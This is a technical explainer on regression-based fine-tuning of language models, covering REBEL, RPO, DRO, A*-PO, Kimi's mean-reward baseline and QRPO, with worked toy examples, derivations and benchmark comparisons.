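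If every regression were perfect, each round would multiply the current probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale them. The toy case with $\beta = 1$ would go as follows.

| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1.534 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.808 | 0.010 | 1.798 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.922 | 0.002 | 1.920 |

The first round gives the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$, and the second gives the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.5$. In general, $T$ perfect rounds have the same effect as a single round with $\beta/T$. So in REBEL, $\beta$ sets the size of each step, and the number of rounds determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. With enough rounds, the policy would answer B every time, which is the collapse that the KL penalty was meant to prevent.

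Gao and colleagues prefer the moving reference because it lets them prove that the policy improves. When the reference stays at the initial policy, as in the method of Mao and colleagues, successive policies can move back and forth within a limited distance of it, and steady progress is hard to prove. To keep some pull toward the initial policy $\pi_0$, a developer can subtract $\beta_0 \log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from the reward before each round. If each round is solved exactly, the policies then converge to the optimal policy for $\beta_0$, provided the steps aren't too large.

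### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

If its regressions are perfect, REBEL is an old algorithm called mirror descent. Ordinary gradient ascent limits each step by the straight-line distance it covers. Mirror descent uses a distance better suited to the problem, usually KL divergence for probability distributions. Each step maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy, and the solution is the reweighting in the table above.

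Gao and colleagues list three known guarantees that follow from this connection: the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, each step's KL divergence is bounded if the reward is bounded, and after $T$ rounds the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $1/T$. The bound on the shortfall also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 1,080, while the number of responses is about $10^{470}$.

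A neural network can't reweight every response separately, because changing its parameters changes many probabilities at once. The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, approximates this reweighting. It multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as each parameter changes. This makes the step large in parameters that barely affect the distribution and small in parameters that affect it strongly.

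Gao and colleagues show that this update is what REBEL becomes if one solves the regression only roughly. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters $\theta_t$, the change in log-probability is approximately $\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y|x)^{\top}\delta$. Putting this into the squared loss gives

$$\Big(\beta\big(\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y|x) - \nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y'|x)\big)^{\top}\delta - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2,$$

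which is an ordinary linear regression with $\delta$ as the unknown coefficients. Its smallest solution is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y|x)\, A(x,y)\big],$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, and $A(x,y)$ is the response's reward minus the current policy's average reward for that prompt. Both $F$ and the expectation average over an equal mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$. This is a natural policy gradient step. In the language of numerical optimisation, it is one step of the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces a nonlinear least-squares problem with a linear one.

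The derivation relies on sampling one of the two responses from the current policy, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_t}$ over the policy's own responses is zero, which removes the cross terms. In the toy case, where each response can have its own parameter, the linear approximation of the margin is exact, so the natural policy gradient and mirror descent give the same update.

The Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. REBEL avoids computing it by running an ordinary optimiser on the squared loss for several steps. Its guarantees therefore depend on how well the optimiser solves the regression.

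### Coverage in place of full support

Gao and colleagues also prove a weaker result that allows for imperfect regression. They assume that the mean squared error in each round is at most $\epsilon$, measured on pairs like those in the training data. The error on a particular response can be large, and they expect that it sometimes will be. They then compare REBEL with any policy $\pi^\dagger$ one might have hoped to reach. At least one of the policies from the $T$ rounds falls short of $\pi^\dagger$ in expected reward by no more than a constant times

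$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\dagger(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

The number $C$ measures coverage. It is large when $\pi^\dagger$ often gives a response that $\mu$ rarely produces, so the regression has few examples of that response. In the toy case with $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy that always answers B has $C = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$.

For a language model, $C$ can be enormous. If a policy always gives one particular 100-token answer, and $\mu$ gives each token of that answer a probability of one half, then $C$ is about $10^{30}$ and the bound is useless unless $\epsilon$ is practically zero. The bound is more informative for policies that stay close to $\mu$. When $\mu$ is the reference policy and rewards span a range of 2, the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ has a $C$ of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit rises to $e^{20}$,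 or about 500 million. The bound therefore guarantees that REBEL can compete with policies that improve modestly on its data, but not that it can find good responses that its data almost never contain.

### Separating the target from the distance

A regression loss involves choosing a target, which is the value the margin should have, and a distance, which determines the penalty for missing that target. People often treat these two choices as one, as when they attribute every difference between DPO and reward regression to DPO being "logistic" and reward regression being "squared".

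Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, keep the choices apart. Their framework, RPO, grew out of a loss that NVIDIA used in 2024. It sets the target to

$$g = s\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. (Sun and colleagues write $\eta$ for $s$, which has nothing to do with the $\eta$ in REBEL.) They consider two distances. One is the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-g)^2$. The other turns both the target and the margin into probabilities, $\sigma(g)$ and $\sigma(m)$, and takes the KL divergence between them. Up to a term that doesn't depend on the policy, this is

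$$-\sigma(g)\log\sigma(m) - \big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is the DPO loss with a soft label, as though a fraction $\sigma(g)$ of judges had preferred the first response. The loss is smallest when the margin equals the log odds of that fraction, which is $g$. In the toy case, with $s = 1$, the target for B over A is 1 and the soft label is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The logistic and squared losses are both smallest at a margin of 1, so both give $\pi(B)/\pi(A) = 1.631$.

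DPO is the logistic loss with an infinite target. As $g$ grows, the soft label approaches 1 and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m)$. DPO's margins therefore keep growing because of its target, not because of the logistic function.

Several other methods fit the same scheme. Conservative DPO (cDPO), by Mitchell (2023), uses the same soft label, below 1, for every pair. BRAIn, by Pandey and colleagues (2024), takes its soft labels from a reward model. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues (2024), uses win rates as rewards.

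| Target margin | Squared distance | Logistic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | no usable loss | DPO |
| The same finite value for every pair | IPO (1/2) | cDPO |
| Gap between reward scores | reward model distillation, REBEL | BRAIn, NVIDIA's original RPO |
| Gap between win rates | REBEL for cyclic preferences | DNO |

The squared loss and the logistic loss are minimized by the same policy only when each pair has one fixed target and the policy can match every target. Suppose a pair appears twice in the data, scored by two reward models that give gaps of 0 and 6. The squared loss is smallest at the average gap, 3. The logistic loss averages the soft labels for the two gaps, 0.5 and 0.998, and is smallest at a margin of 1.09.

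The squared and logistic losses also weight errors differently when the policy can't match every target. The squared loss penalizes a miss of 1 equally at any gap. The logistic penalty is 0.120 for a margin of −1 when the target is 0, but only 0.005 for a margin of 4 when the target is 5. The smaller penalty at large gaps seems sensible if the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, since gaps of 4 and 5 both mean that one response is predicted to win nearly always. It is less suitable if the scores measure something like profit, where the last unit matters as much as the first.

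In either loss, the optimal policy depends on the scaling factor $s$ only through $s/\beta$. In the squared loss, changing $s$ is just another way of changing $\beta$, but in the logistic loss it also changes the soft labels. Sun and colleagues tuned $s$ between 1 and 100 in their offline runs. At 100, a reward gap of only 0.1 becomes a label of 0.99995, so training is very close to DPO.

### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B

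NVIDIA developed RPO while training Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model released in 2024. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the model with DPO on 160,000 preference pairs. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell throughout DPO training, even when the preferred response was good. The policy also tended to overfit, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. To counter these problems, NVIDIA added a small supervised loss on the preferred responses.

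Most of the preference labels came from NVIDIA's own reward model, so the size of each reward gap was already available, but DPO discarded it. Some rejected responses were far worse than the preferred ones, while others were only slightly worse. DPO pushes the probabilities in both kinds of pair apart without limit, so the policy can unlearn good responses that were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, RPO's target is to multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by 2.7 for a reward gap of 0.1, and by about $10^{13}$ for a gap of 3.

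NVIDIA therefore followed DPO with three rounds of RPO, using the logistic distance, $s = 1$ and 300,000 pairs. The first round used the DPO-trained model as both its starting point and its reference. Each later round used the model from the previous round, much as REBEL does. NVIDIA kept the supervised loss on preferred responses, with a very small weight.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
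|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompts whose instructions the model followed, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |

All four scores were higher at the end of RPO than after DPO, and much of the improvement came in the first round. However, the RPO stage also had nearly twice as many pairs as the DPO stage, a looser filter on the preferred responses and a better starting model, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the reward gaps. Sun and colleagues later compared the losses in a controlled setting and found that offline DPO and logistic RPO performed about equally well.

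### The same gradient as a reinforcement learning method

Regression with the squared distance and fresh samples makes the same update as reinforcement learning, even though regression has a target and reinforcement learning is only meant to increase the reward.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples a response and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to each prompt and scales each response's update by its reward minus the average reward of the other $K-1$. Subtracting this average makes the updates less noisy without changing their mean.

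Write $R_k = r(x,y_k) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y_k|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)\big)$ for the penalised reward of response $k$. With $s = 1$, the error in the pairwise regression is $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m = R_1 - R_2$, so the loss is $(R_1 - R_2)^2$. Only the log-probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, and the gradient is

$$-2\beta\Big[(R_1 - R_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1|x) + (R_2 - R_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_2|x)\Big].$$

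A step against this gradient changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its own penalised reward minus the other's. That is the RLOO update for $K = 2$, up to a constant. Sun and colleagues prove the general case, with the loss

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)^2.$$

The normalising constant cancels here too, because subtracting the average of the others removes any term that all $K$ responses share. At the optimal policy, all penalised rewards are equal, so the loss and the RLOO update are both zero.

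The match holds only if the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an old dataset, the RLOO formula no longer estimates the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, but the regression still has the right optimum, provided the data cover the responses well enough. In REBEL, the policy equals its reference at the start of a round, so the first gradient step is an RLOO step with no penalty if both responses come from the current policy. Further steps on the same pairs shrink as the margin approaches its target and stop when it gets there, whereas RLOO without a penalty would keep raising the probability of the better response for as long as the pair was reused.

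PPO doesn't fit into the framework. Sun and colleagues explain that RPO assigns credit to whole responses, while PPO assigns it to individual tokens.

Regression on groups of responses has since spread to image generators. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. The exact probability of an image is intractable in these models, so they approximate the implicit reward by how much better the policy removes noise from the image than the reference does. Given $N$ scored images for one prompt, they apply a softmax to the scores, which turns them into positive weights that add to one, and then subtract $1/N$ from each weight. The ideal implicit reward of image $i$ is

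$$\frac{N}{2\lambda}\Big(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax weight and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large implicit rewards. The targets are finite and sum to zero within the group, but their gaps are not proportional to the reward gaps. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $\lambda = 1.5$ and a softmax temperature of 1 give targets of 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Two equal steps in reward become steps of 0.42 and 0.15, so this method doesn't aim at the $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularised objective.

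### Win rates as targets for cyclic preferences

All of this assumes that a single score can represent each response, which is impossible when preferences are cyclic. Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to this case by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often one response beats another. A response's score is then twice its win rate against the current policy, minus 1, so it ranges from −1 (always loses) to 1 (always wins).

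In practice, the developer samples a third response $y''$ from the current policy, compares both $y$ and $y'$ with it, and uses the difference between the two results as the regression target. A single comparison is noisy, but the average target minimizes squared loss, so with enough data the margin approaches the difference between the two scores. The win rates here are against the current policy, rather than a fixed distribution as in IPO, so the targets change every round.

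Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A beats B and loses to C, so its score is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. B's score is −0.3 and C's is 0.2. One perfect round with $\beta = 1$ moves the probabilities to 0.542, 0.218 and 0.240. C is now more likely than B, which makes A's score slightly negative, so the next round lowers A's probability.

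The aim is a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, it gives each response a probability of one third. The individual policies circle around this point without settling on it, but their average over many rounds comes close to it if $\beta$ is large enough to keep the steps small.

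## Regression on the reward of a single response

Reward model distillation and REBEL need two scored responses to each prompt, and plenty of feedback doesn't come in pairs. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up has rated one answer and no other. With a single response, there is no second $\beta \log Z(x)$ to cancel the first, so the loss has to contain the full target from the exact solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

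Researchers in reinforcement learning call $\beta \log Z(x)$ the *optimal value*, $V^*(x)$, because it is the highest value the KL-regularised objective can reach on the prompt (1.329 in the toy case with $\beta = 1$). Developers have found four ways to handle this term: train a second network to predict it, estimate it from samples of the reference policy, use the mean reward of a group of responses in its place, or change the reward so that $V^*(x)$ becomes a known constant.

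An exact target determines more than a pair does. In the toy case, B's target is 0.671, and meeting it gives B its optimal probability, $0.3\,e^{0.671} = 0.587$. The pair A–B fixes only the ratio between their probabilities, so both could still lose nearly all their probability to C. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, make this their main argument for single-response targets. They add that a pairwise loss can lower the probability of one response in a pair even when both are better than what the policy currently produces.

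The price is that an error in $V^*(x)$ does damage. If a developer subtracts some other number $b$, the targets for all responses to the prompt shift together, and the probabilities needed to meet them add up to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{V^*(x) - b}{\beta}\Big)$$

instead of 1. A value that is 0.1 too low gives a sum of 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$.

### Learning the term with a second network

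Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a value network $V(x)$ alongside the policy. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

over $\pi$ and $V$ together, on a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and scores. The scores can come straight from users, so DRO doesn't need a reward model.

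At the optimum, $V$ and $\pi$ depend on each other, but the developer doesn't have to enforce this relationship. Richemond and colleagues prove that $(\pi^*, V^*)$ is the only pair with zero loss, provided the data source and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses. The proof is nearly the same as for reward differences.

With only one response per prompt, the condition fails badly. If the toy dataset contains only B, with its reward of 2, the loss is zero at the correct solution, where $V = 1.329$, but also when $V = 2$ and the policy stays at the reference. A value network that memorised the reward for each prompt would therefore leave the policy nothing to learn. This doesn't happen if the network has to generalise across prompts, or if some prompts have several responses, as they could in the data that Richemond and colleagues used.

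In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline only reduces noise, because the responses come from the current policy. When they come from another source, $\mu$, a wrong $V$ biases the policy. If $\pi_V$ is the best policy for a fixed $V$, and $V^{\pi_V}$ is the value function that would fit $\pi_V$ best, Richemond and colleagues show that

$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\Big| \le \frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y}\Big|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\Big)\Big|.$$

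The bound is zero if either the value function is right or the policy matches the data. Otherwise the two errors multiply, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the product.

The main drawback of DRO is that it needs a second network to estimate the value. Richemond and colleagues tried to do without it by having the policy network output the value as well. After 10,000 training steps, a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate networks, but only 55.5% with a shared one.

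In the full experiments, Richemond and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback dataset, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from single responses but, by their account, assumes the same normalising constant for every prompt in a batch. DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. They tried three penalty strengths for KTO but ran DRO only at its default of $\beta = 1$. However, KTO accepts only good or bad labels, so they labelled each response by whether its score was above the batch average, while DRO used the scores themselves. As with ODPO, part of the gain may come from the extra information.

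Matrenok and colleagues object that training two networks jointly gives up the simplicity and stability that make regression attractive. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) instead criticizes DRO for treating a whole response as one action. If a reward model scores each step of a proof, DRO can use only the total, not the individual step scores. The other three approaches have the same limitation because they also regress on one score per response.

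### Estimating it from reference samples

The optimal value is a kind of average over the reference policy's responses:

$$V^*(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it by sampling. Their method, $A^*$-PO, has two stages:

1. For each training prompt, sample $N$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and compute $\hat V(x) = \beta\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\big)$.
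2. Repeatedly sample one response per prompt from the current policy and take a few gradient steps on the squared loss, with $\hat V(x)$ in place of $V^*(x)$.

The reference policy stays fixed, so the first stage happens only once. Because this stage needs no gradients, developers can run it in parallel on fast inference software. The second stage needs neither a value network nor a second response.

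The estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the true value is 1.329. The estimate from a single sample is that response's reward, which averages 1.1. The average estimate rises to 1.212 with two samples and about 1.30 with eight.

How many samples a developer needs depends heavily on the reward. Brantley and colleagues mostly consider mathematics problems, where a response scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability $p$, then

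$$V^*(x) = \beta\log\big(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big),$$

and $p$ is the only unknown. Brantley and colleagues prove that the error stays under control as long as $p$ is not too close to zero on any prompt. At $p = 0.05$, for example, 50 samples contain at least one correct answer more than 90% of the time.

$Z(x)$ is much harder to estimate when the rewards are scores from a learned reward model. Matrenok and colleagues consider rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, and calculate that a usable estimate at $\beta = 0.1$ would require roughly $10^{40}$ samples. Nearly all of the average comes from responses whose rewards are about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains any. The true $V^*$ in this example is 5, but 20 samples would typically give an estimate of about 1.6.

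The theory of $A^*$-PO uses a single $\beta$, but in their experiments Brantley and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ to estimate the value and $\beta = 0.001$ to train the policy. If one of a prompt's eight reference responses is correct, the estimate is 0.294, while the optimal value at $\beta = 0.001$ would be 0.998. To meet the training targets that result from this estimate, the policy's probabilities would have to add up to about $10^{306}$ instead of 1.

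Training works anyway, most likely because the second stage uses fresh responses. When responses are close to on-policy, the baseline has little effect on the mean update, so the policy still moves towards the optimum at $\beta = 0.001$. But a better baseline makes the updates less noisy, which matters a good deal with one response per prompt. Performance on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose as $N$ increased and levelled off around $N = 8$. It also rose as the first-stage $\beta$ fell from infinity, where $\hat V$ is the mean reward, towards 1/8. As this $\beta$ approaches zero, $\hat V$ approaches 1 for any prompt with at least one correct sample, and Brantley and colleagues suspect that this optimistic value would hinder training.

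They compared $A^*$-PO with PPO, REBEL and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses per prompt and uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 62.8% on MATH500:

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory (%) | KL from the reference | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
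| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| $A^*$-PO | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

$A^*$-PO and REBEL are roughly tied on accuracy. $A^*$-PO solved eight more problems on MATH500, but REBEL was level or slightly ahead on the three other benchmarks. $A^*$-PO has a more convincing advantage in training time, taking about half as long as PPO and GRPO, including its first stage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 16,384 tokens, it needed 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, while REBEL ran out of memory. $A^*$-PO also moved the policy less than PPO and GRPO did. Using the reference samples to drop problems that the reference policy failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% without hurting accuracy.

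### The mean reward of a group

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a simpler substitute for its Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 models, both from 2025. For each prompt, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates a group of responses, and their mean reward $\bar r(x)$ takes the place of $V^*(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kimi}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

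The reference here is $\pi_t$, so it changes each round, as in REBEL. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, to their knowledge, K1.5 and K2 were the first to use a loss of this form. The reward can come from any source. Brantley and colleagues count K1.5 among the models trained with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the final answer against a known solution.

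Computing the mean reward takes little computation because it needs no second network or separate sampling stage. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) compares it with a more careful estimate that averages $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x))$ over the group. DRO's second network would learn this value, but computing it directly requires running every response in the group through the policy being trained. Moonshot's version avoids that work by leaving out the log-ratio term.

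When the policy still equals $\pi_t$, the second term is zero, so the careful estimate equals the plain mean. Both are below $V^*$ because the average reward minus the KL penalty never exceeds $V^*$, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows. As the policy improves, the plain mean stays the same, but the careful estimate approaches $V^*$, because at the optimum every response has a penalised reward of $V^*$.

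In the toy case with $\beta = 1$ and $\pi_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the mean reward is 1.1 instead of 1.329.

| Response | Target with the mean baseline | Probability needed to meet it | Probability at the lowest loss | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.452 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| C | −1.1 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The probabilities in the third column add up to 1.257, so no policy can meet all the targets. The best compromise has an expected reward of 1.479, compared with 1.534 for the optimal policy.

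The problem is smaller when $\beta$ is larger. The shortfall of the mean is approximately the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$, and at $\beta = 10$ it is 0.024. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shortfall is 0.78, and the required probabilities add up to about 2,430. The policy with the lowest loss then answers A 10.5% of the time, while the optimal policy does so less than 0.01% of the time.

Huang and colleagues show where the compromise comes from by splitting the loss in two. Write $u$ for the implicit reward relative to $\pi_t$, and $\bar u$ for its average over responses from $\pi_t$. Then

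$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kimi}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((u - \bar u) - (r - \bar r)\big)^2\Big] + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The mean of a squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of the average error. The targets $r - \bar r$ average zero, while the implicit rewards average $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi)$, which gives the second term. The first term, the centred squared error, has the right optimum for the same reason that pairwise regression does.

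The second term is zero only if the policy doesn't move at all, so it penalizes any improvement, on top of the restraint that $\beta$ already provides. At the optimal policy in the toy case, the first term is zero and the second is 0.052. At the compromise, the first is 0.009 and the second is 0.029, so the total is lower.

The same algebra works for any baseline $b$, and turns the second term into $\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi) - (b - \bar r)\big)^2$. With $b = V^*$, this is zero at the optimal policy. A baseline above $V^*$ would favour moving too far, whereas the mean reward at least errs towards moving too little. Huang and colleagues also find that, in a simplified model where only the last layer of the network is trainable, the loss with the mean baseline is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss with the exact baseline is convex only locally.

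Fawkes and Hartford write that the mean is a good approximation if the policy has barely moved from $\pi_t$, or if $\beta$ is small. The second condition seems to conflict with the toy case, where a small $\beta$ makes things worse. The term Moonshot leaves out is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which shrinks with $\beta$ for a given policy, but a smaller $\beta$ also moves the optimum further from $\pi_t$. In the toy case at $\beta = 0.1$, A's implicit reward at the optimum is −0.88, which is not negligible.

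The bias matters more the longer training stays on each batch. The first gradient step is an ordinary policy gradient, as in REBEL, and the extra penalty appears only in later steps on the same responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the centred error falls at least as fast as $1/\beta^4$, so a developer can limit the bias by choosing a large $\beta$, accepting smaller steps and running more rounds. The developer can instead estimate $V^*(x)$ from the group with the formula from $A^*$-PO. Huang and colleagues credit this version to K1.5 as well, and list OAPL and KARL, both from 2026, among the later methods that use it.

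### Quantiles in place of rewards

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that nobody has to estimate $V^*$. Their starting point is that $Z(x)$ depends on the reference policy only through the distribution of its rewards, since it is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over that distribution. If the distribution had a known shape, one could calculate $Z(x)$ exactly. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), gives it one by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

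$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

A response that beats 90% of reference responses has a quantile of 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, 10% of reference responses have a quantile below 0.1, 20% have one below 0.2, and so on. The quantiles are therefore uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the reward model or the reference policy. The normalising constant becomes an easy integral:

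$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

For small $\beta$, the −1 is negligible and $\beta\log Z \approx 1 + \beta\log\beta$. The loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(q(x,y) - 1 - \beta\log\beta - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the constant $\beta \log Z$ is 0.770, so a response gains probability only if it beats at least 77% of reference responses. A response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.7 times as likely, a median response falls to 7% of its original probability, and the best responses become 10 times as likely. In general, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most about $1/\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the optimal policy resembles best-of-$N$ sampling (drawing $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score) with $N = 1/\beta + 1$.

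The developer still has to estimate each quantile by sampling reference responses before training and counting how many have a lower reward than the training response. This count is far less noisy than an average of exponentials, because no single sample can dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt.

QRPO discards the size of the rewards. Any transformation that preserves their order leaves the targets unchanged. If a prompt's responses are all about equally good, their quantiles still run from 0 to 1, and training separates them as strongly as it would separate very good responses from very bad ones. A response that beats every reference response has a quantile of 1, however large or small the difference in reward. NVIDIA introduced RPO to keep this information about reward gaps.

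In the toy case, the quantiles of C, A and B are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The reward gaps were both 1, but B is now only 0.3 above A, while A is 0.5 above C. These gaps just reflect how common each response is. (With only three responses, the quantiles aren't uniform either. The formula for $Z$ gives 1.718 at $\beta = 1$, while the correct value is 2.067. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards that take few values.)

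Because quantiles don't preserve the size of reward differences, the gap between a right and a wrong answer depends on how often the reference policy is right. If it is right with probability $p$, a right answer has a quantile of 1 and a wrong one has $1 - p$, so the gap is $p$. The gap is 0.9 for a problem that the reference policy solves 90% of the time, but only 0.05 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Rare successes on hard problems, which are arguably the most instructive, therefore get the smallest advantage over wrong answers. A developer can apply a further function to the quantile and still calculate $Z$ exactly, but the function is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the actual reward gaps.

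Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a preference loss that replaces the implicit reward with the response's average log-probability per token. They trained 225 models with each method, using two starting models and two chat datasets, and took all rewards and preference labels from the same reward model, ArmoRM. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

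| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and roughly level with the best alternative on Mistral. They also trained the Llama model to solve LeetCode programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 20.9% for the starting model. In all these experiments, REBEL ran for only one round with a fixed reference, without the fresh samples that Gao and colleagues relied on, so these results are weak evidence of how well REBEL works as they designed it.

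QRPO's success on Magpie-Air seems better explained by its finite target for each response than by the richer information in absolute scores, to which Matrenok and colleagues credit its results. They used a single reference response per prompt on this dataset, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training response beat that reference and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learned only whether each response scored higher than the reference. The responses in Magpie-Air came from a stronger model than the starting ones, so most of them presumably did. Training would then largely have consisted of raising the probability of good responses by a factor of $1/\beta$ and stopping there.

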